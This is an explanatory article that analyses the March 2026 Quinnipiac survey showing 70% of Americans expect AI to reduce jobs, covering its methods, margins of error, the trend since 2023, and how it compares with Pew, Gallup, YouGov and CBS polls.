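# The 2026 Quinnipiac survey on AI and jobs: 70% of Americans expect fewer jobs

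## What the survey asked and what it found

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a national telephone survey of US adults about artificial intelligence (AI). Quinnipiac, a private university in Connecticut, conducted the survey from 19 to 23 March 2026 and released the results on 30 March. Seventy percent of adults expected advances in AI to lead to fewer job opportunities for people. Thirty percent of employed adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete. Fifteen percent of all adults said they would be willing to have a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor.

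Some press reports confused these two figures. The 70% is the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce jobs in the country as a whole, and the 30% is the share of workers who worry about their own jobs. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), published on the day of the release, opened with the claim that growing majorities feared AI would take away "their jobs". But the majority expected fewer job opportunities in general, and most workers had little or no concern about their own jobs. The technology site TechSpot reported the 30% as a share of all participants, but interviewers put that question only to people with jobs, who make up 63% of adults in the poll. The worried workers are therefore about 19% of all adults.

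### How the pollsters reached people

The Quinnipiac University Poll began in 1988 and is part of the university's marketing and communications office. It worked with the university's School of Computing and Engineering and its School of Business on the AI survey. The university pays for the polling, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that the pollsters do not poll on behalf of candidates or organizations, so no AI company or trade union paid for these questions. A marketing office presumably wants press coverage, but it has no obvious stake in whether Americans are pessimistic or optimistic about AI.

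In March, 1,397 adults took part in the survey, 800 of them employed. It used random digit dialing, in which a computer generates landline and mobile numbers at random and live interviewers call them, so nobody could volunteer. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *Methodology*, interviewers call between 5 and 9 in the evening on weekdays, with further hours at weekends. They try an unanswered number at least three times and can interview people in Spanish. In its statement on a May survey, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) adds that interviewers who reach a landline ask for the adult in the household with the next birthday, which keeps the sample from overrepresenting people who usually answer the phone. Interviewers conducted 1,184 of that survey's 1,316 interviews by mobile phone.

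A sample of this kind is a probability sample, meaning that people are selected at random and each member of the population has a known chance of being selected. An online poll that anyone can click on does not use such a sample, and people with strong feelings about the subject may be overrepresented in it. The pollsters explain the idea with an analogy from George Gallup, a founder of American opinion polling, who said that a cook needs only a spoonful to know how the soup tastes. Random selection is like stirring the soup. If the soup is well stirred, the size of the pot hardly matters, which is why about a thousand people can represent more than 250 million adults.

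Even a random sample ends up unrepresentative because some people answer the phone and others don't. Pollsters correct for this by weighting, which means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age and education. If half of the people interviewed have a college degree but only 38% of adults do, each graduate counts as 0.76 of a person (38 divided by 50) and each non-graduate as 1.24 (62 divided by 50). The Quinnipiac University Poll weights by gender, age, education, race and region to match Census figures, and in May it also weighted by party and 2024 presidential vote.

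The March figures seem to be weighted. The 800 workers were 57% of the people interviewed, but the published tables list 63% of adults as employed. The most likely reason is that retired people were easier to reach than working people, so the pollsters had to give workers' answers more weight. (A trend sheet lists 67% as employed and 37% as not employed, which totals 104%, so 63% must be the correct figure for the employed.) Weighting corrects only the imbalances that pollsters know about and can measure. If people who distrust technology are also less willing to talk to a stranger on the phone, adjusting for age or region won't fully make up for their absence.

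The margin of error is the range around a survey percentage that allows for chance in who ended up in the sample. For a simple random sample, the maximum margin in percentage points is 98 divided by the square root of the number of respondents, which gives 2.6 points for 1,397 people. The Quinnipiac University Poll reports 3.3 points because its margin includes the extra uncertainty that weighting adds, called the design effect. Its margin for the 800 workers is 4.3 points.

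The margin of error puts the share of adults who expect fewer jobs between about 67% and 73%, and the share of workers worried about their own jobs between about 26% and 34%. Pollsters usually work at 95% confidence, which means that if they repeated the survey many times with fresh samples, about 95 of every 100 such ranges would contain the true figure for the whole population. The margin covers only chance, not bias from leading questions or from people hanging up.

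### The three questions

The Quinnipiac University Poll numbers its questions in the order interviewers ask them, and the AI questions begin at number 16. The first 15 had appeared five days earlier in Quinnipiac University Poll's *More Voters Think War with Iran Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026). They covered Donald Trump, the two parties, the war with Iran (then in its fourth week), the economy, gasoline prices, and how hard it would be to pay an unexpected $1,000 bill. These topics could have put people in a dark mood before anyone mentioned AI, but nobody knows whether they did, because the pollsters did not try a different order on part of the sample.

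Interviewers then introduced AI as technology that lets computers complete tasks that humans typically do, such as creating text and images and making decisions. This is a fair short definition, but it also describes AI as doing people's work, and respondents heard it before they gave any view on jobs. Interviewers asked twelve more questions, on topics including excitement, concern, trust, harm and regulation, before the one about employment.

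That question, number 29, asked all respondents whether advancements in AI were likely to lead to a decrease in job opportunities for people, an increase, or not much of a difference. Seventy percent chose a decrease, 7% an increase and 18% not much of a difference, while 5% gave no opinion. The share expecting a decrease was 56% in April 2025.

The 5% without an opinion on the jobs question looks low compared with the responses to the previous question. Interviewers had just asked whether the people leading AI development represent the respondent's interests, and 46% chose the option of saying they did not know enough to answer. The jobs question did not include that option. People may well have firmer views about employment than about who runs the AI companies, but some of the 70% probably hold their belief loosely and would have said so if the interviewer had made it easy.

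Interviewers put Question 31 only to people who had said they were employed in any capacity, asking how concerned they were that AI "may make your job obsolete". Ten percent were very concerned and 20% somewhat concerned, which together make the headline 30%. Another 21% were not so concerned, and 48% were not concerned at all.

A person can be somewhat concerned about many things at once. Earlier in the same survey, interviewers read out eleven personal financial concerns and asked which was the biggest. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that only 4% of registered voters picked losing a job, from any cause, while 21% picked healthcare costs. The comparison is loose, because registered voters include retired people with no job to lose, but it suggests that for most of the 30% who said they were concerned, AI was one of several worries and not the biggest.

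In question 36, interviewers again asked all adults, employed or not, whether they would be willing or unwilling to have a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor, assigned their tasks and set their schedule. Fifteen percent said willing, 80% said unwilling, and 5% gave no answer. Interviewers offered no middle option and didn't specify the pay, the kind of work, or whether a human manager would supervise the program.

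### Who expects fewer jobs

Every group for which the pollsters published figures had a majority expecting fewer job opportunities. The groups differ in how large that majority was.

| Group | Decrease | Increase | Not much difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 70% | 7% | 18% |
| Gen Z (born 1997–2008) | 81% | 4% | 12% |
| Millennials (1981–1996) | 71% | 6% | 20% |
| Gen X (1965–1980) | 67% | 7% | 20% |
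| Baby Boomers (1946–1964) | 66% | 10% | 20% |
| Silent Generation (1928–1945) | 57% | 13% | 20% |
| Democrats | 78% | 6% | 12% |
| Independents | 73% | 6% | 16% |
| Republicans | 61% | 10% | 24% |
| Women | 74% | 5% | 16% |
| Men | 65% | 9% | 20% |
| White-collar workers | 71% | 4% | 22% |
| Blue-collar workers | 73% | 7% | 15% |
| Household income under $50,000 | 72% | 8% | 16% |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 76% | 6% | 14% |
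| $100,000 to $200,000 | 71% | 6% | 21% |
| Over $200,000 | 63% | 11% | 23% |

Each row below the top one covers only part of the sample, so its margin of error is wider than 3.3 points. Gaps of two or three points therefore mean little, including the one between white-collar and blue-collar workers. The lack of a clear difference there is a little surprising, because the AI tools most people have tried write text and analyze data, which is office work.

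Expectations differ most by age. The share expecting a decrease in jobs falls from 81% in the youngest generation to 57% in the oldest, and the three generations in between differ little from one another. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, said in the release that familiarity with AI and optimism about the labor market were moving in opposite directions. This holds across the generations, as 64% of Gen Z said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, compared with 11% of the Silent Generation.

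High-income households don't fit this pattern. Among people in households with more than $200,000 a year, 61% claimed to know a great deal or a good amount about AI, nearly as many as in Gen Z, but they were the least likely of any income group to expect fewer jobs. So familiarity alone does not seem to make people pessimistic. A person's position in the labor market may matter more, since a 22-year-old is trying to get established and someone in a rich household usually already is. The Quinnipiac University Poll did not publish the jobs answers broken down by knowledge of AI, so the link between familiarity and pessimism can't be checked directly.

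Democrats were 17 points more likely than Republicans to expect fewer jobs. Much of the gap comes from the 24% of Republicans who expected not much of a difference, twice the share among Democrats. Only 10% of Republicans expected AI to increase job opportunities. The parties differed more on regulation, with 88% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans saying the government does not do enough to regulate AI.

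The expectation of fewer jobs was part of a broader souring on AI in the same survey, even as more people used it. Fifty-one percent of adults had used AI tools to research something they were curious about, up from 37% in April 2025, and the share who volunteered that they had never used AI fell from 33% to 27%. Trust barely changed, with 21% thinking they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, compared with 22% a year before. Fifty-five percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44%, and 74% thought the government was doing too little to regulate it. The expectation of harm was little changed, at 53%, in a second survey with the same title, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September.

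### What the jobs question leaves open

Seventy percent is a large majority, but the question was rather vague because it had no time horizon. A respondent who expected a year of weak hiring for new graduates and one who expected most work to vanish by 2050 would both have answered "a decrease".

The question also didn't specify the size of the change, so a fall of 1% in the number of openings would count as a decrease, as would a fall of half. Interviewers didn't ask how sure people were. Respondents had to say what AI was "likely" to lead to, which could mean anything from a slight lean to near certainty.

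The word "opportunities" is also ambiguous. It could mean existing jobs, in which case a decrease means layoffs, or it could mean openings, in which case a decrease means employers hire fewer people while current employees keep their jobs. Hiring can fall for years without layoffs. If a company stops replacing people who leave, applicants have fewer openings but no one is dismissed. An employee there could reasonably expect fewer job opportunities for people and still feel secure in their own job.

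The question was also, at least implicitly, about the net change in jobs. Someone who thinks that AI will eliminate many jobs and create nearly as many new ones would have to estimate the difference during a phone call and report only the direction of the change. The question covered only the number of opportunities, so a respondent who expected as many jobs as before, but worse paid or duller ones, would belong among the 18% who said that AI would not make much of a difference.

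## How precise the figures are and whether worry really rose

The jobs question is vague, but that matters less for a comparison over time, because interviewers asked it in the same words in April 2025 and March 2026. People probably understood "job opportunities" in much the same way both times. The share expecting fewer opportunities rose from 56% to 70%. The share expecting more fell from 13% to 7%, the share expecting not much of a difference from 24% to 18%, and the share with no opinion from 7% to 5%.

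In May 2023, an earlier Quinnipiac poll also asked workers how concerned they were about their own jobs. The trend sheet has the full answers (Quinnipiac University, 2026).

| Concern that AI may make own job obsolete (employed adults) | May 2023 | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very concerned | 8% | 6% | 10% |
| Somewhat concerned | 16% | 15% | 20% |
| Not so concerned | 22% | 22% | 21% |
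| Not concerned at all | 55% | 56% | 48% |
| Very or somewhat concerned | 24% | 21% | 30% |

Worry dipped slightly and then rose. In its April 2025 release, Quinnipiac called the 21% "essentially unchanged" from 2023. The main change since then is that fewer workers are completely unconcerned.

### Could chance explain the rise?

Each poll used a new random sample, so each percentage could be a few points too high or too low by chance. To judge a change between two polls, we need the margin of error for the difference. We can't calculate it directly from the printed margins because they are not on the same basis.

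In April 2025 the pollsters reported a margin of 2.5 points for 1,562 adults and 3.3 points for 867 workers. These are the margins for a simple random sample, calculated as 98 divided by the square root of the sample size. The April margins therefore leave out the design effect, while the 2026 margins of 3.3 and 4.3 points include it. The pollsters seem to have changed their practice in the summer of 2025. In June, Quinnipiac University (2025) still reported the simple margin for a poll of 979 voters, but in September Quinnipiac University (2025) included the design effect in the margin for a New York City poll. Most of the increase from 2.5 to 3.3 points comes from this change in reporting.

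The 2026 margins of error imply a design effect of about 1.6 for the 1,397 adults. The simple margin would be 2.62 points, and the reported one is 3.3, which is 1.26 times as large. The design effect is the square of that ratio because it applies to the variance, which grows with the square of the margin. The 1,397 weighted interviews were therefore about as informative as 880 interviews in a simple random sample. For the 800 workers, the simple margin is 3.46 points and the reported one is 4.3, which gives a design effect of about 1.5.

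The design effect appears to have been similar in 2025. Quinnipiac University (2025) reported a margin of error of 2.6 points without the design effect and 3.4 points with it for the 1,407 registered voters it interviewed on the same dates in April 2025. Those margins imply a design effect of about 1.7, so 1.6 is close enough, though it slightly understates the poll's margin of error.

With a design effect of 1.6, the 2025 margin for all adults becomes 2.5 times the square root of 1.6, or about 3.1 points. To get the margin for the change between two separate samples, square both margins, add the squares and take the square root. For 3.3 and 3.1 points, the result is about 4.5 points. This is less than their sum because the two samples are unlikely to have large errors in opposite directions at once. The 14-point rise is about three times the 4.5-point margin, so chance is not a plausible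 explanation.

A poll's published margin of error applies to results near 50%, where sampling error is largest. The margin is smaller for results closer to 0% or 100%. With the design effect included, the 2025 margin for workers is about 4.1 points at 50% but 3.4 points at 21%, and the 2026 margin is 4.3 points at 50% but 3.9 points at 30%. The margin for the difference between the two years is therefore about 5 points, or about 6 if the 50% margins are used. The 9-point rise is well above both.

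The rise since 2023 is much closer to the margin of error. According to The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* (2023), that year's poll covered 1,819 adults and had a margin of 2.3 points, which again leaves out the design effect. Workers made up 56% and 57% of the people interviewed in the two later polls, so I estimate that the 2023 poll included about 1,040 workers. With the same design effect of 1.5, the margin for the difference between 2023 and 2026 is about 5 points, and the rise was 6. Since the published figures are rounded, the actual rise in the samples could have been barely more than 5. Worry probably did increase, but I wouldn't rely heavily on this result.

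The 2025 figure may also have been a little low by chance, which would make the later rise look bigger than it was. The fall from 24% to 21% was well within the margin of error, so it is reasonable to treat the two early polls as measurements of the same level, about 22.5%. SurveyMonkey's *CNBC Workforce Survey May 2023* (2023) similarly put the share of workers worried about AI at 24%, and Gallup (2023) put the share worried about technology in general at 22%. The best estimate of the increase is probably 7 or 8 points, measured from 22.5%, with a margin of error of just under 5 points.

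### A share of workers, and a rise in points

TechSpot was not alone in reporting the 30% as a share of everyone. Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026) also gives the answer as 30%. Multiplying each year's figure by the share of adults with a job gives about 15% of all adults in 2023, 13% in 2025 and 19% in 2026. (Using the misprinted 67% from the trend sheet would give 20% for 2026, so the error makes little difference here.)

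Some of the other 81% of adults may also have been worried. About 43% of all adults were workers with little or no concern, and 37% had no job and weren't asked the question. Those without jobs include students about to look for work and people who have recently lost a job, some of whom may be more anxious about AI than people in established jobs.

Government Technology also describes the rise from 56% to 70% as a 14 percent increase, but it is an increase of 14 percentage points, or 25% relative to the starting share. The two measures differ more for worry about one's own job, which rose from 21% to 30%. That is an increase of 9 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms.

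### Changes in method between the polls

Even a rise too large to be chance could come from a change in the pollsters' methods. In April 2025 they weighted the adult sample only to Census figures, but by May 2026, according to Quinnipiac University (2026), they were also weighting it to party identification and the 2024 presidential vote. They may have made this change early enough to affect the March figures.

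A change in the sample's party mix can't have produced the 14-point rise. In April 2025, 65% of Democrats and 51% of Republicans expected fewer jobs, a gap of 14 points. To raise the total by that much, the sample would have had to go from entirely Republican to entirely Democratic. Moving 5% of the sample from one party to the other would have changed the total by less than a point. The expectation also grew within each group, by 10 points among Republicans, 13 among Democrats and 16 among independents. Even for voting intention, where party matters most, Morris (2026), in *Democrats' edge in midterms polling depends on how pollsters weight by party*, put the effect of updating a poll's party targets at only about 2 points on the Democrats' lead.

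The rise in worry about one's own job was smaller, so it is more sensitive to the sample's party mix. In March 2026 the worried share was 34% among employed independents, 26% among Republicans and 24% among Democrats, so a sample with more independents would show more worry. Weighting those answers by the party mix of the April 2025 voters gives a total of about 28%, and weighting them by that of the May 2026 adults gives about 29%. That one-point difference is trivial next to the 9-point rise since 2025, but large enough to matter for the comparison with 2023.

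The pollsters interviewed people only in English in April 2025, but by May 2026 they also offered Spanish. If 5% of the March interviews were in Spanish and all of those people expected fewer jobs, including a similar group in the April 2025 survey would have raised its figure from 56% to 58%, still far below 70%.

The questions before the jobs item changed too. In 2026 interviewers asked everyone early on how concerned they were about AI, and 80% said very or somewhat concerned. The 2025 survey had no such question. People who have just expressed concern about AI may feel some pressure to be consistent when they are offered the same four answers about their own job. But in 2025, shortly before asking about job opportunities, interviewers asked whether people would be comfortable with AI screening job applications. Most were not, and this could have made them gloomier about work. The effects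 of the two changes may roughly cancel out, but nobody tested them. Fox News (2026) warns in the notes to its January poll that question wording and order can influence results, in addition to sampling error.

One reason to trust the comparison is that several other answers hardly changed. The share of adults who said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI was 47% in 2025 and 45% in 2026. The share who felt AI affected their daily lives a lot was 21% in both years. If the pollsters had reached a different kind of person in 2026, these answers would probably have changed too.

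### What the margin of error leaves out

The largest unknown is how the people who never took part would have answered. The method notes for April 2025 and May 2026 do not include a response rate, but such rates can be low even in other high-quality surveys. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organization NORC, recruits a standing panel at random and invites some of its members to each survey. For a May 2025 survey, AP-NORC (2025) reported that 26.1% of the households it approached had joined the panel, 77.8% of those had stayed, and 13.7% of the members it invited had completed the questionnaire. Multiplying these rates gives an overall response rate of 2.8%.

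A low response rate biases a poll only if the people who answer think differently from the people who don't, but the bias can then be large. Suppose that 3 in 100 people respond and 70% of them expect fewer jobs, but only 60% of the other 97 do. The true figure is then just over 60%, and interviewing more of the kind of people who respond won't bring the poll any closer to it.

A live interviewer can also affect answers. A worker may not want to tell a stranger that software could do their job, in which case 30% is too low. Other respondents may never have thought about AI and jobs but answer to be polite.

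These problems affect the estimated share of people who expect fewer jobs more than the estimated rise in that share. If people who refuse to take part were 10 points less likely to expect fewer jobs in both years, the true shares would be roughly 46% and 60%. The rise would still be 14 points, because an error that stays the same cancels out of the comparison. The error would have to have grown a great deal in eleven months to account for the whole rise, and there is no obvious reason why it would have.

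Figures for small groups are less precise, and chance alone can make them misleading. The Quinnipiac University Poll gives margins of error for subgroups only on request, but a poll by AP-NORC (2026) on the same March dates shows how quickly margins widen as groups get smaller. Its margin was 4.0 points for all 1,150 adults, 5.9 for 534 Democrats, 6.7 for 377 Republicans and 8.8 for 239 independents.

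Quinnipiac's samples of white-collar and blue-collar workers are too small to establish that worry rose in either group on its own, let alone that it rose faster among white-collar workers. The share worried about their own jobs went from 25% to 32% among white-collar workers and from 20% to 22% among blue-collar workers, which fits the idea that AI mainly threatens office work. But each group had only about 300 people, and the margin of error for each change is over 8 points.

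The increase among the youngest adults is on firmer ground. The share of Gen Z expecting fewer jobs went from 61% to 81%. If the pollsters interviewed about 200 of them each time, the margin for the change would be about 11 points, and the rise was 20. (The 2026 group also includes people born in 2008, who were too young for the earlier poll.)

### What two or three readings can show

Two polls can show that opinion was different in April 2025 and March 2026, but not how it changed in between. The share of Americans expecting fewer jobs may have climbed steadily, jumped in the last few weeks before the second poll, or peaked in the winter and already begun to fall. The rise also cannot continue at the same rate for long, because another 14 points a year would take the share to 84% in 2027 and 98% in 2028.

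Worry about one's own job also didn't rise steadily across the three polls. It did not increase in the nearly two years between the first two, even though AI tools improved a lot in that time. All of the measured rise came in the following year.

The polls also interviewed different people each time, so the 9-point rise is a net figure. Some workers may have stopped worrying while a larger number started. The figure covers only employed people, so it excludes those who worried in 2025, then lost their jobs and had not found new ones by the 2026 poll, even though they have the most direct experience of the problem.

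## What other surveys find about jobs in the country as a whole

Other pollsters, using different samples and questions, mostly got results similar to Quinnipiac's 70%. In four other national polls from 2026, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs was 63%, 65%, 71% and 79%, an average of just under 70%.

The closest match comes from the Pew Research Center, which surveyed 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June. Pew asked whether, over the next 20 years, AI would lead to more jobs, lead to fewer jobs or not make much difference. People could also answer "not sure". Seventy-one percent expected fewer jobs, as McClain and Park reported in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). The margin of error was 1.8 points, according to Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026).

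In Gallup's business survey with Bentley University, a higher share, 79%, expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next 10 years (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). Pew and Gallup both survey standing panels that they recruited at random, as Roser explains in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026), a comparison of AI polls on the website Our World in Data.

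The two lower figures come from the polling company YouGov, whose panel members sign themselves up and get paid for their answers. YouGov (2026) found 63% in a February poll for *The Economist*. CBS News (2026) found 65% in a poll that YouGov ran for it in May.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Time horizon | Fewer jobs | More jobs | Little or no difference | Unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
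| YouGov for *The Economist* | 13–16 February | – | none | 63% | 7% | 12% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac | 19–23 March | 1,397 | none | 70% | 7% | 18% | 5% |
| Gallup | 4–11 May | 3,270 | 10 years | 79% | – | – | – |
| CBS News | 13–15 May | 2,064 | none | 65% | 18% | 17% | not offered |
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June | 3,488 | 20 years | 71% | 5% | 10% | 15% |

Quinnipiac, Pew and Gallup, which used probability samples, have the three highest figures. Quinnipiac's 70% is the lowest of the three, so there is no sign that it is too high for a poll of its kind. YouGov's volunteers may be slightly more comfortable with technology than other Americans.

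Pew's similar result also eases some doubts about how Quinnipiac ran its poll. Most of Pew's respondents answered online, without an interviewer, and Pew varied whether "more jobs" or "fewer jobs" came first. It still got 71%, so the order of the answers and a wish to please the interviewer probably did little to raise Quinnipiac's figure. Pew also asked about "jobs" where Quinnipiac asked about "job opportunities", so the ambiguity of "opportunities" doesn't seem to have mattered much.

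The CBS News poll also found a similar party gap, with 74% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans expecting a decrease in jobs. That is a difference of 18 points, compared with 17 in Quinnipiac's poll. Women were 9 points more likely than men to expect fewer jobs in Quinnipiac's poll, but CBS News found no gender gap, with 65% of both women and men expecting a decrease.

### How wording affects the numbers

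The 9-point gap between Gallup and Quinnipiac is too wide to be chance, because the margin of error for the difference is about 4 points if the two polls have similar design effects. Roser warns that a slight change in a question's wording or different answer options can shift results considerably. Negative views of AI in general outnumbered positive ones in all five random-sample polls of Americans that Roser compared, but by very different amounts.

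Much of that variation comes from whether people can choose a middle answer. Gallup let respondents say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did so, while 39% said more harm and 9% said more good. Quinnipiac had people choose between more harm and more good, and got 55% and 34%. Negative answers therefore outnumbered positive ones by more than four to one in Gallup's poll and by less than two to one in Quinnipiac's. (The questions also differed in scope, since Quinnipiac asked about people's day-to-day lives.)

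Quinnipiac's jobs question had a middle answer, "not much of a difference", which 18% chose. Without it, the share expecting a decrease could have been between 70% and 88%. The wording of the middle answer can matter too. Someone who expects AI to eliminate a few thousand jobs nationwide could tell Quinnipiac or Pew that it won't make much difference. CBS News asked whether AI would "not have any impact", so the same person would have to answer "decrease". That should have made the CBS figure higher than the other two, but it was lower, so the effect can't be large.

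YouGov's two polls give a rough idea of how a "not sure" option affects the results. In February, 18% of respondents gave none of the three main answers, presumably because most of them were unsure. In May, everyone in the CBS poll had to choose one. The share expecting a decrease was only 2 points higher in May, while the shares expecting an increase and no effect were 11 and 5 points higher, respectively. The polls were three months apart and used separate samples, so this is not a proper experiment, but it suggests that unsure people mostly pick something other than a decrease when they have to choose.

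If the same is true of the 14% who told Pew they were not sure, removing that option would have raised Pew's 71% by only a point or two. If the unsure are instead left out of the calculation, 83% of Pew's respondents with a definite view expected fewer jobs, against 74% of Quinnipiac's, and the two polls look less similar. The YouGov comparison is a reason to prefer the first approach, though not a very strong one.

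The time horizon has a less obvious effect. Quinnipiac and YouGov didn't specify one, and between 63% and 70% of respondents expected fewer jobs. Pew and Gallup did, and got 71% and 79%. The reason may be that some people expect AI to have little effect on jobs soon but a large one eventually. They could answer "fewer jobs" when asked about the next decade or two, but might think only of the near future when the question gives no period.

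Pew's 20-year figure is 8 points lower than Gallup's 10-year figure, although a longer horizon should produce a higher figure because jobs have more time to disappear. Perhaps people don't pay much attention to the exact number of years. To isolate the effect of the time horizon, a pollster would have to ask random halves of the same sample about different horizons.

### Predictions and worries

Some polls on different questions have produced nearly the same number as Quinnipiac's. In August 2025, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. The radio station AM 1460 The Answer reported on another poll under the headline *70% of Americans 'concerned' AI will take jobs*, which gives the same figure as Quinnipiac's.

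These results don't replicate Quinnipiac's 70%, because being concerned about something is different from expecting it. A person can be concerned about an outcome that they think has only a one-in-five chance of happening, and someone about to retire may expect fewer jobs and not mind much. Asking about concern made the Reuters/Ipsos question easier to agree with, but specifying permanent unemployment for "too many" people made it harder. The match with Quinnipiac's figure is probably a coincidence.

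People also readily say they are concerned about almost anything bad, even if they don't expect it to happen. Roser cites a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That is slightly more than the 70% who said in March that they expected fewer job opportunities, but it probably doesn't mean that more Americans predict human extinction than predict a weaker job market.

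A single poll can produce very different headlines. Da Costa's *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans* reported that concern rose from 68% to 73% in a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 Americans. The American Bazaar's *Over 50% Americans fear job loss over AI, new poll shows* (2026) appears to cover the same poll but leads with a much lower figure.

Polls from the autumn mostly asked about attitudes and priorities. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) described Americans in September as optimistic about scientific advances but concerned that AI may take jobs. In October, an AP-NORC poll found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about 8 in 10 also said it was highly important for the government to protect the country's workforce, but people could hold that view without expecting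 AI to change the number of jobs.

One October poll did cover the number of jobs, and its respondents looked much less pessimistic than Quinnipiac's. The polling company CivicScience surveyed more than 7,300 adults online for the news site Axios from 1 to 26 October. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported a net score of −30.4 for the idea that AI will create more jobs, meaning negative responses exceeded positive ones by about 30 percentage points. The equivalent gap in Quinnipiac's poll is 63 points.

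People who expect no change in the number of jobs should also reject the claim that AI will create more of them, which should make the Axios score worse than Quinnipiac's. A likely reason it is milder is that respondents tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them. Some may also have chosen a neutral answer, if they had one.

The same respondents had a net score of +10 for faster economic growth. They were more hopeful about AI's effect on growth than about its effect on employment. Berkowitz presents this as a gap between what people think AI will do collectively and what it will do to them individually, but the statement about whether AI will create more jobs is also about the country as a whole.

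### Whether expectations rose as fast in other polls

Pew and Gallup also found a rise, but a smaller one than Quinnipiac's 14 points in eleven months. Pew's figure rose 7 points in nearly two years, from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Gallup's rose 6 points, from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026, but it had been 75% before 2025, only 4 points below the latest figure. The 8-point difference between Quinnipiac's rise and Gallup's 6-point rise is probably not just chance, because the margin of error for that comparison is roughly 5 or 6 points.

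The three pollsters' results differ more in earlier surveys than in 2026. In April 2025, Quinnipiac found that 56% expected fewer jobs, well below Pew's 64% the previous summer and Gallup's 73% the same year. Quinnipiac's sample may have been unusually optimistic that April.

Another possible explanation is that Quinnipiac's question gave no time horizon. In early 2025, many people may have thought that AI would reduce jobs eventually but not soon. They would have chosen "fewer jobs" in Pew's 20-year question, but some of them might have told Quinnipiac that AI would not make much of a difference. If by March 2026 they thought the losses were close, Quinnipiac's figure would have jumped while Pew's and Gallup's rose more slowly. Part of the 14-point rise would then come from people who already expected job losses but now expected them sooner. No poll has tested this directly, but it fits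 the numbers fairly well.

YouGov found no significant change between September 2025 and February 2026. If opinion in the country as a whole was equally stable, most of Quinnipiac's rise came either before that September or in the month or so before its interviewers started calling on 19 March. Pew's and Gallup's results, from May and June, show no sign that expectations had swung back by early summer.

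### Young adults

Pessimism about jobs has grown faster among adults aged 18 to 29 than among most other Americans. In Pew's polls, the share of this group expecting fewer jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, while the shares in older groups rose by 3 to 8 points. In Gallup's polls, the share of young adults expecting fewer jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a single year. Gallup also found that the share of young adults who expected AI to increase the number of jobs fell from 14% to 5%, close to the share among everyone else.

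Answers to a separate question show the same trend. McClain and Park report that 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 47% in 2025 and 31% in 2021. This was the first time Pew had found a majority in this age group.

It is much less clear that young people are now the most pessimistic age group. In Quinnipiac's poll, Gen Z, which covers nearly the same ages, was the most pessimistic, with 81% expecting fewer jobs. In Pew's, adults under 30 were about as likely as people aged 30 to 64 to expect fewer jobs, and only those 65 and over were less likely, at 63%. In Gallup's, adults under 30 were 9 percentage points less likely to expect fewer jobs than people aged 45 to 59. In the CBS poll, they were the least pessimistic group, with 57% expecting a decrease, compared with 65% to 70% in the older groups.

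Small samples explain some of the disagreement. If Quinnipiac interviewed about 200 members of Gen Z, the margin of error for its 81% is about 7 points, and the true figure could be close to Pew's 73%. But chance can't explain the 24-point gap between Quinnipiac and CBS News.

The CBS result is probably the less reliable of the two, because panels that people sign up for can give inaccurate results for young adults. Roser leaves polls of this type out of the comparison and cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3%.

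People who rush through a survey for the money and click almost any answer could produce a result like that. The CBS data show a faint hint of the same problem. Thirteen percent of respondents under 30 chose the first answer on the list, that government policy "certainly will" make sure AI is used appropriately, compared with 3% to 5% in the older groups. The younger respondents may have meant it.

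CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) treats the age difference as real and suggests that young people may be less likely to expect job losses because they are more familiar with AI. Quinnipiac's Tamilla Triantoro had linked familiarity with AI to greater pessimism about jobs. Since familiarity has been used to explain opposite findings, it doesn't tell us much about either.

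Other evidence tends to support Triantoro's view. In the CBS poll, 73% of white respondents with a four-year degree expected fewer jobs, compared with 66% of those without one. Da Costa notes that college graduates in the Reuters/Ipsos poll used AI tools heavily and were the most worried about losing work to them. The richest households in Quinnipiac's poll are an exception.

### Experts, executives and other countries

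The public is more united than the experts. In Pew's poll, people who expected fewer jobs outnumbered those who expected more by 14 to 1. McClain and Park note that experts still disagree. Many warn that AI threatens jobs, while others, including Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, have argued that it creates them.

TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) mentions a survey by the consulting firm Mercer in which 99% of executives expected AI to lead to job cuts within two years. But an executive could expect cuts at some companies and still think that enough hiring at others will leave the country with as many jobs as before.

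Americans are also more pessimistic than people in most other countries. Pew surveyed 37 countries for its 2026 study, and Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, describes widespread pessimism about AI's effect on jobs and economic inequality. TechSpot gives the figures. The median share expecting fewer jobs over the next 20 years was 46%, meaning that half of the countries were above that level and half below it. The United States was third with 71%, behind South Korea and Australia with 76% each. (The American figure appears to be the one from Pew's June poll, so it doesn't count as another replication.)

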